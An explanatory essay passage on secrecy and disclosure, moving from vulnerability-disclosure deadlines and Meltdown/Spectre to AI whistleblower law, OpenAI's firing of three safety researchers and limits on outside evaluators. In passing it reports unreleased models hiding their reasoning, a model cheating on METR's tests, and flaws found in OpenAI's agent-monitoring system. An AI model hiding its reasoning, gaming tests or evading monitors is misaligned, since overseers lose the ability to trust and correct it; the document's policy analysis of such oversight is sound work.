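Academics rediscovered differential cryptanalysis between 1988 and 1990. Keeping the method secret for about 15 years had probably stopped some criminals and foreign governments from using it. But DES was already protected, so its users gained little from the secrecy. Designers of other ciphers didn't know to guard against the method, and academics used it to break versions of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Anyone relying on a cipher like FEAL might have been better off if IBM had published the method.

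### Software flaws and the 90-day deadline

Software researchers have tried to limit how long such secrets last. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure usually works like this:

1. Someone finds a flaw and privately gives its maker enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The maker confirms the flaw and works out which products it affects. If several companies have to act, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University may bring them in.
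3. The maker writes and tests a fix, and agrees a publication date with the finder.
4. The maker releases the fix, tells customers to install it, and usually credits the finder.
5. The finder publishes the technical details, sometimes after giving customers extra time to install the fix.

A researcher who privately reports a security flaw can publish it at the deadline even if the maker hasn't fixed it. Researchers adopted deadlines because some makers ignored private reports for months or threatened to sue the people who sent them. In the 1990s many researchers responded by publishing flaws immediately, which forced makers to act but also helped attackers. A deadline gives the maker time to fix the flaw but limits the delay, since someone less honest may find it too.

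In 2000, the CERT Coordination Center set a deadline of 45 days for software makers to fix a flaw before it was made public. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, set its deadline at 90 days when it began in 2014, and has since reported that makers fix more than nine in ten of the flaws it finds in time. In 2025, the team began making an announcement within about a week of reporting a flaw to the maker, naming the product and the deadline but giving no technical details.

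#### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in computer processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory. An attacker could use those traces to work out passwords and other secrets. The flaws affected most of the world's computers and phones.

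Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported the Spectre and Meltdown flaws to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017. Other researchers found them independently. Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline for publishing would have ended on 30 August, but the repairs required changes to operating systems as well as chips, so Google agreed to wait. The companies eventually settled on 9 January 2018 as the date for disclosure.

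The insiders mostly told organisations that could help fix the problem for large numbers of people, including Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and some Linux developers. Keeping the group small reduced the risk of a leak. If each organisation has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep the secret is about 90 per cent for ten organisations (0.99^10) and 37 per cent for a hundred.

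But the people choosing the group had commercial interests, and they left out some organisations that badly needed to know. Many smaller cloud companies, which keep different customers' data on the same machines, learned of the flaws from the news. The developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, heard only in late December. The US government's computer emergency team also learned from public reports. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some Chinese technology companies before it told the US government. Intel later told Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws.

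The embargo ended early because Linux developers were making their changes in public, and other programmers noticed the unusual hurry and guessed the cause. A British technology site published the story on 2 January, and the companies confirmed the flaws the next day. Although the companies had kept the secret for 216 days, Intel had to withdraw some of its fixes within weeks because they made computers restart unexpectedly.

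### The biologists who paused in public

Biologists in the 1970s announced a danger before they knew whether it was real. They had learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting and joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Another biologist objected in 1971, and Berg postponed the experiment.

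In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would combine bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, along with several lawyers and reporters who had agreed to hold their stories until the meeting ended. The scientists replaced the pause with safety rules that required tighter containment for riskier experiments. The US government issued its own rules the following year and later relaxed them as the danger came to seem smaller.

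Critics complained that scientists had decided most of this among themselves, and that the meeting had focused on accidents and set aside weapons and ethics. But because the worry was public, other people could intervene. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and appointed a panel of residents, who allowed it to resume with extra safeguards.

Berg could speak openly because he mainly feared an accident. Publicly warning that a modified bacterium might escape didn't help anyone cause an escape, and it encouraged other laboratories to be careful. Szilard, by contrast, feared that an enemy would use what he published. Similarly, an AI company may have good reason to hide how its model breaks into computers, but it has less reason to hide that the model ignores instructions, since outsiders would mostly use that information to protect themselves.

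### Four conditions for protective secrecy

These cases suggest four tests of whether secrecy protects the public or the person keeping the secret. The insider should be able to say who would harm whom, and how, if the information came out. The secrecy should have a time limit, because dangers pass and people get used to silence. An outsider should know the secret and be able to object. And the insider should eventually publish, so that others can judge the decision to keep the secret.

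| Case | Named harm | Time limit | Who else knew | Later publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breit's committee, from 1940 | A German atomic bomb | None | Physicists and journal editors | Promised from the start |
| IBM and differential cryptanalysis | Attacks on other ciphers, but not named in public | None | The NSA, which wanted the secrecy | Yes, after others rediscovered it |
| Meltdown and Spectre | Theft of passwords and other data | 90 days, then extended | Google, academics and rival companies | Yes, after 216 days |
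| DuPont and C8 | None | None | 3M, its supplier | Mostly through lawsuits |
| Mythos Preview, before its announcement | Cyberattacks | None made public | Chosen launch partners | Yes, 42 days after staff got access |

None of the cases in which insiders kept a secret to prevent harm is perfect. Breit's committee set no deadline for ending the secrecy, but it could hardly have done so without knowing how long the war would last. A date for reviewing the secret is a reasonable substitute, and might have made physicists reconsider in May 1945.

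Anthropic handled Mythos Preview fairly well. Attackers could have used details of the flaws the model found, and 42 days is close to the 45 that the CERT Coordination Center allows. Anthropic also told selected organisations first, through Project Glasswing, which gave them time to repair their software. But Anthropic chose both the date and the organisations, and the launch partners had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with it.

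OpenAI's decision to withhold the technical details of GPT-4 is harder to assess. In its technical report, OpenAI cited both competition and safety, but did not say which details were dangerous or when it might publish them. Readers therefore cannot tell how much it would have published if it had no competitors.

The case for secrecy is weaker for the unreleased models that Mills described in November 2026. Saying in general terms that some of them had reportedly hidden their reasoning would not help an attacker much, so this news is closer to Berg's worry than to Szilard's. Neither company had given a date for publishing its test results. OpenAI's embedded evaluators could meet the condition that someone outside knows, but only if they are allowed to see these models and take their concerns to a regulator.

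#### Would an announcement make things worse?

Companies can reply that announcing a powerful model speeds up their competitors. The history of fission supports this argument, since Joliot's paper prompted official research in two countries within months. OpenAI's forecasters also predicted that a quieter launch of GPT-4 would help slow the AI race.

This is a good argument for keeping a secret from competitors, but they may be the outsiders most likely to hear it anyway. AI researchers change jobs, share friends and talk to the same business partners. If rivals already know roughly what a model can do, silence mainly keeps the news from the public. Nobody has measured how often rivals already know, so announcements may still sometimes speed up the race.

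Another objection is that silence would be more honest, because announcing a dangerous ability is good marketing. A company that says its model is too powerful to sell attracts attention and investors, and outsiders can't test the claim. OpenAI was accused of this kind of marketing in 2019, when it called its text generator GPT-2 too risky to release in full.

A company can profit from a true warning, so its motive alone doesn't show whether the warning is false. A better test is whether outsiders can check the claim. A software maker can confirm a reported flaw, whatever it thinks of the company that reported it, and mathematicians can check a Lean proof in the same way. A claim that outsiders can't check deserves much less trust.

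A company worried about both objections could combine Szilard's plan with Project Zero's recent practice. When it finds a dangerous ability, it could give a regulator a dated, confidential account and tell the public only which field the ability concerns and when it will publish more. Rivals would still learn that something was possible, but such a short notice would bring the company little publicity, and people who had to prepare would know where to start.

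## What do employees owe the public, and who protects them if they speak?

When a company keeps quiet about a danger, its employees have to decide whether to keep quiet too. In October 2026, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman about two OpenAI employees who had faced this choice. Months before the Hugging Face breach, the two had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers took this account from The New York Times.

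An employee may still think an unreleased model is unsafe after hearing that answer. Philosophers disagree about when she should become a whistleblower, an insider who reveals danger or wrongdoing at her organisation to people who might stop it.

### Preventing harm

Richard De George, an American business ethicist, developed his account around 1980 while writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. He set five conditions:

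1. The company's product or policy will do serious harm to the public.
2. The employee has told her immediate superior.
3. If that achieved nothing, she has tried every other route inside the company, up to the board.
4. She has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and that this is worth the risk to herself.

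An employee who meets the first three conditions may go public. She has a duty to do so only if she meets all five.

An unreleased model can meet De George's first condition even though no customer uses it, as the Hugging Face breach showed. The two OpenAI employees seem to have met the second. To meet the third, they would have had to go to the board. If the board had done nothing, De George would have considered it permissible for them to speak publicly.

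The last two conditions are much harder to meet. An employee's best evidence will usually be test results that belong to the company, and she may break her contract by copying them. Outsiders can't repeat the tests without the model. The company can also say, perhaps truthfully, that it is already working on the problem. De George would therefore permit many AI employees to speak but require very few to do so.

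He probably asks for too much evidence. A regulator with legal powers can demand documents, so an employee may only need to tell it which ones to ask for. His third condition also takes time to meet, so it suits a case like a badly designed car better than an attack by AI agents that is over in three days.

### Refusing to take part

Michael Davis, a philosopher who writes about engineering ethics, thought De George had misdescribed what whistleblowers do. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he pointed out that they often prevent no harm. His example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. Boisjoly argued against the January 1986 launch but was overruled, and he told a presidential commission about it after the explosion had killed seven people.

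Davis thinks Boisjoly had to speak because he would otherwise have remained complicit in a wrong. An employee has this duty when she belongs to the organisation voluntarily, learned what she knows through her work there, and believes that the organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that her own work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks. Those beliefs must be both justified and true.

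Suppose an engineer tests an unreleased model for signs that it evades monitoring and finds several. Her company then tells the public that its tests found nothing worrying. Davis would say that she has to correct the statement, even if nobody has been hurt and nobody is likely to listen, because the company is using her work to mislead people. Resigning might not be enough, since her tests would still lend support to the false statement after she left.

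Suppose an accountant at the same company comes across her results. He has contributed almost nothing to the deception, so under Davis's theory he has little or no duty to reveal it. De George would ask him the same five questions he would ask the engineer. That seems right if many lives are at stake, because the people in danger need the warning no matter who gives it.

Davis's account better explains why safety staff have a special responsibility, while De George's gives more weight to what a disclosure would achieve. The two accounts also treat mistakes differently. Under Davis's theory, an engineer who misreads her results never had a duty to disclose, even if she worked carefully, but she cannot know this when she decides whether to speak. She can reduce the risk of error by asking colleagues to check her reasoning.

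### When several people know the same secret

An employee is rarely the only person who knows about a danger, and when any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member in effect decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem with a hypothetical group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

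Suppose that ten employees know a secret that would do more harm than good if it came out, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging disclosure to be good. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one discloses is:

1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40

With 50 employees, the chance is 92 per cent. Colleagues who share information and assumptions also tend to share mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, though not below 5 per cent.

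Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that each person be more reluctant to act alone than her own judgement suggests. She could ask the others who know, accept a majority decision, or leave the matter to an institution that everyone trusts. They say the unilateralist's curse also applies when any one person can block an action. If ten managers can each veto the publication of an incident, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly doing so, the company will suppress about 40 per cent of the incidents it ought to publish.

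Employees can also fail in the opposite way, by each waiting for someone else to speak. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose ten employees all know that the public should hear about a danger. Having it revealed is worth b to each of them, and whoever reveals it loses c. If c is smaller than b, an employee who was the only one to know would speak. But when others know too, each can hope to get b without losing c.

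In the model, each of n people stays silent with probability s. Speaking is worthwhile only if the others might all stay silent, so the two choices balance when s^(n−1) × b = c. The chance that nobody speaks is then:

s^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

In a model where employees who know of a danger each decide whether to speak without seeing what their colleagues do, more people knowing can make it more likely that nobody speaks. If the harm to the person who speaks is half as large as the benefit of speaking, the chance that nobody does is 25 per cent when two people know and 46 per cent when ten do. Real employees can wait to see whether a colleague speaks, but the model still helps explain why a danger can be common knowledge inside a company and unknown outside it.

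Reducing what an employee loses by speaking makes it much more likely that someone will speak. If legal protection cut this loss, c, from half of b to a quarter, the chance that all ten stay silent would fall from 46 to 21 per cent. But protection would also encourage mistaken employees to speak, so it matters whom they may tell. An official can check a mistaken report before anyone else hears of it, whereas a post on social media is permanent.

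### The "right to warn"

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that departing OpenAI staff had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had given up his equity so that he could speak freely, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised, and the company said it would not enforce the agreements.

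On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, because it mostly covers illegal conduct and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

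The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- to give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

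The last request resembles De George's third condition. It would let an employee break confidentiality, but only as a last resort.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported OpenAI's response that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee. Neither was the independent route the signatories wanted, because the company ran the hotline and board members led the committee. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories accused the company of recklessness but gave few details. Their confidentiality agreements may explain why, but readers were left with little to judge.

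Members of Congress then wrote to OpenAI. Senator Schatz's office asked whether the company followed the strict non-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for OpenAI whistleblowers, said such requests were "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect of the old agreements, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following whistleblower disclosure, senators demand answers from OpenAI*.

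### What the law protects

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has protected some AI employees since January 2026. It applies to companies that train the largest models and also requires them to report some risks.

SB 53 covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of a critical safety incident, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. It doesn't cover contractors, or employees in other jobs who notice a danger. A covered employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, her own managers, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. A company may not punish her for this or forbid it by contract.

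The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The act also lists the kinds of incident that count, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

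This threshold excludes many dangers an employee should report. The faulty dosing model in the earlier example could do terrible harm without causing a single catastrophic incident. An employee who reported this fault would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers all employees but requires reasonable cause to believe the employer has broken a law.

An employee who sues under SB 53 needs to show only that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who files one.

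The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and two members of the House introduced a matching bill. It would protect contractors as well as employees, including when they report a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had not broken a law. Both bills went to committee. There is no sign that Congress had passed either by the time OpenAI dismissed its three researchers.

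In November 2025, the European Union's AI Office opened an online channel through which people who work with an AI developer can report breaches of the EU's AI Act. They can write anonymously, in any official EU language, and receive questions through an encrypted inbox. From 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive was due to protect people who report such breaches.

| | Whom it protects | Whom they may tell |
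|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the most serious risks | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
| Federal bill | Employees and contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
| EU directive | Anyone who learned of a breach through work, including contractors | Employer, authorities and, in some cases, the public |

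Of the three, only the EU protects someone who goes to the public. She must usually have reported to the authorities first and given them three to six months to act, unless she has reasonable grounds to believe that the danger is imminent or that reporting would bring retaliation. This protection is close to what the "Right to Warn" signatories requested, but it is of limited use to most employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, because a researcher in San Francisco can write to the AI Office but probably cannot use European law to get her job back.

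### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on or around 1 October 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives that date. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals the same day in a statement to several news organisations, without naming the researchers.

All three worked on safety. Wang co-led OpenAI's programme for writing safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, they led a paper, written with researchers from several companies, which argued that developers should preserve this ability.

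By the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models think for longer while writing down less of their reasoning, which endangered the ability to read it. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one in August. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and had permission to talk about it with Greenblatt, to whom he sent a version without company secrets.

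Meanwhile, Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the technology site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a technique that made the model more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", though he shared the worry about companies racing to build models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m.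 and fired them.

Most of this sequence of events comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It is the fullest account of the case and relies partly on interviews with the researchers.

#### What the researchers say

Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really fired him for spending months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking its designs, which he denies doing.

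OpenAI gave Wang a different reason. She says it accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, the executive had given her access for recruiting, she had asked IT to remove it nearly a year earlier, and the messages were mixed with her own on her phone. She opened a sensitive email by mistake in September and reported it within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes it harder to understand what Wang did wrong.

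On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny that they were the source for The Information and say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They write that OpenAI was still working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was taking part. They also mention a rumour about a leaked board memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI had raised with them.

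They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, avoid changes that make its models harder to monitor, and state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

#### What OpenAI says

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a note that Financial Express prints in full in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found that the three violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and had also uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. They declined to give details, saying that the company generally keeps employment matters private.

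One reason to take this seriously is that the design of OpenAI's models is among its most valuable secrets. That October, when Anthropic agreed to let METR's staff work inside the company, it told employees to share information with them, except about model architectures. Disappearing messages also prevent an employer from checking what an employee sent, though Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

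OpenAI had also tolerated much open criticism. By the researchers' count, 394 of its employees signed that summer's petition to pace AI development. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Korbak had said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Mowshowitz accepts that the company may have legal reasons for withholding its evidence, but he thinks outsiders have good grounds for doubting it.

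One of those grounds is that OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. By his account, which Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8*, he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also says the company had earlier given him a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. The similarity between the cases makes the researchers' suspicion more understandable, but it cannot show why OpenAI fired them two years later.

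#### Were they whistleblowers?

Politicians quickly called the researchers whistleblowers. Representative Greg Casar, who led the letter from House Democrats, wrote of "apparent whistleblowers". The word doesn't really fit the researchers' own account, because they say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company and had permission for the conversations they did have. If they are right, De George's and Davis's theories hardly apply to those conversations, because the researchers were doing their jobs.

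If OpenAI is right that the employees it fired passed on secrets, the law probably would not protect them. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, made this point in a post that Nolan quoted on 5 October. California protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company, but not those who tell private third parties or the press. Bullock knew of no law protecting disclosure to an outside safety organisation and said there "probably shouldn't be" such protection. He had not yet decided whether OpenAI was right to fire them.

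There is a good argument for the existing rule. Anyone can set up a safety organisation, including people who work for a competitor or a foreign government, and an employee who could lawfully give secrets to any safety organisation would hardly be bound by confidentiality. Public officials, by contrast, have legal duties and can demand further evidence.

But officials often lack the expertise to understand what an employee tells them about a model's design. METR and Redwood researchers, working with OpenAI's permission, produced the detailed independent account of the Hugging Face breach. A legislature could deal with both problems by approving a short list of evaluators that employees may report to, and holding those evaluators to strict confidentiality.

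SB 53 might still apply to the dismissals, because the researchers had also voiced their concerns inside OpenAI. Their jobs probably made them covered employees. Korbak would first have to persuade a court that he had reported a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A warning that models in general are becoming harder to monitor may be too broad. If he could also show that his internal warnings contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him anyway.

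#### What is not known

OpenAI has not published what information it believes the three mishandled, who received it, or whether all three did the same thing. Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to Nolan. The Journal described a suspected leak about the design of OpenAI's models. Nobody has publicly identified The Information's source, and Greenblatt denies that it was him. It is also unclear what the further breach of trust was and whether OpenAI ever described it to the researchers.

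Documents could help settle some of these questions. OpenAI says its policies are clear, while the researchers say the company was still writing them. The policies in force in August would help show who is right, as would any record of Balesni's permission to speak to Greenblatt. An independent investigator could read both without publishing secrets.

The lawmakers tried to get some of this information in their letter of 29 October, which contained eleven sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

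#### Whom an employee can talk to now

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody has surveyed OpenAI's staff. But the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding it.

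OpenAI told its staff that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz observes that it would have said this whether or not it meant it, and suggests that publishing clear rules for contact with outsiders would be an early test. The company signed agreements with four outside evaluators on 16 November, but employees cannot use all of them as a confidential channel. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report.

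An employee who wants legal protection would do better to go to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. He sued OpenAI the same day over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that the company had developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He wrote in his complaint that the full extent of OpenAI's violations was unknown because the company was not transparent, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He would presumably welcome a well-documented report from an employee.

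Yet the people who told Axios that month about employees' fears over unreleased models did so anonymously. If any of them were OpenAI or Anthropic employees in California, SB 53 did not protect their disclosure to a reporter, and they were relying on the reporter to keep their identities secret.

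## What may outside testers tell the public?

Outside testers sign an NDA to get access to a model, much as employees sign one to get a job. METR's staff tested early versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude while their group was still part of the Alignment Research Center. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, they had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what they found, and METR should not be described as having "audited" either model. Testers can publish more now, but the companies still control much of what the public gets to read.

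### What testers give up for access

An AI company's contract can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes one such contract and notes that technology companies usually impose similar terms on the firms they work with. The public loses little when a payroll firm keeps a client's secrets, but an evaluator may be the only outsider who knows that a model is dangerous.

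Some companies also insist on approving a report before it comes out. OpenAI did this when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that METR changed none of its conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

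METR reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same way. It estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, so it trusted neither figure. OpenAI evidently did not use its review to remove bad news from this report, but that doesn't show how it would treat a finding that might delay a launch.

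Redaction does less damage if readers know what is missing. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, staff member Lucas Sato listed what it had removed: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. He said none of it affected the conclusions. Readers had to take his word for that, but they at least knew what kind of evidence they were not seeing. METR went further that year when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. It publicly assessed the report's redactions and found them justified on balance.

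Testers also need companies to invite them back, which can affect what they write even when no contract restricts it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and information about how the companies used them. None of the four had the right to approve the public report. But METR let participants withdraw without the public being told, until they had approved the use of their non-public information. If a fifth company had joined and then left because METR had found something alarming, the public would still have read a report on four companies. There is no evidence that this happened, but readers can't rule it out.

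METR is unusually frank about the effect of these relationships. It says it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its assessment. A careful researcher might leave out such claims anyway, but these relationships could make her less careful about removing weak claims that please the company.

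Funding evaluators from other sources would only partly solve this problem. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably survive without any particular company's goodwill. Without that goodwill, though, it could not study the company's unreleased models. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

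### Three weeks inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher at OpenAI testing the system that monitors the company's AI agents for misbehaviour. OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on their findings but had agreed to give the public only a broad summary, which they published on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, testers in some earlier evaluations had been free to disclose redactions, but METR and Redwood were not.

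OpenAI had a good reason to keep the long report private. A detailed account of how to evade a monitoring system would help anyone who wanted to misuse OpenAI's agents. The restriction on disclosing redactions is harder to defend, because a note that OpenAI had removed a paragraph on page three would not help an attacker. Without such notes, readers cannot tell whether a summary is vague because the details are dangerous or because they are embarrassing.

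That October, OpenAI told Reuters that its standard practice was to let evaluators say whether it had made major redactions. The pilot's terms, which METR and Redwood had accepted months earlier, seem to have been stricter. Both groups said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

OpenAI also told METR and Redwood that it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it had in use, but they said they had not verified this. In ordinary coordinated vulnerability disclosure, outsiders can often install the repaired software and check it themselves. Here, they would need OpenAI to give them access again. METR and OpenAI have a preliminary agreement to test the monitoring more broadly, according to Mowshowitz, but in November they had not settled the test's scope.

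The summary came out in October, but it described OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding it while the evaluators worked. Readers therefore learned that the monitoring had been weak in July, but had only the company's assurance that it had since improved.

METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack in a separate project. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six days there over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI removed non-public information from their report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They acknowledged that some of their choices reflected a fear of discouraging developers from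 bringing in outsiders after serious incidents.

That fear is reasonable, since no law had forced OpenAI to give them access. But if every evaluator softens its reports so that companies keep granting access, the public may get more reports but learn less from each one.

### What evaluators want and what companies fear

In October 2026 METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, publish their assessments promptly, and say openly what they could not see and what the company had redacted. In a public letter the month before, more than 200 researchers had made broader demands. The signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the techniques behind modern AI, wanted evaluators to control their own findings, get broad access and be protected from retaliation.

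The letter also argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, did not meet this condition. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture had been running a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic would pay for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

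Apollo Research makes a different case for letting outsiders in. A developer may say that it did not train its model to deceive people, but it can't prove this without revealing how it trained the model. Apollo argues that an independent evaluator could examine the secret material and publish only its conclusion. Evaluators could also pool expertise by working with several developers. Companies have little commercial reason to build that expertise themselves, because detecting a scheming model does not make their products stand out.

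Publishing only a conclusion works if people trust whoever reached it. The Senate committee that cleared the NSA of tampering with DES published little more than its conclusion, and doubts about the NSA's role persisted. AI evaluators would be more likely to settle such doubts if several of them, chosen by different people, examined the same evidence.

Companies worry that evaluators will carry their secrets to rivals. An NDA can stop an evaluator from publishing a training method, but she will still know the method when she starts work at another laboratory. Attackers can also steal information from evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

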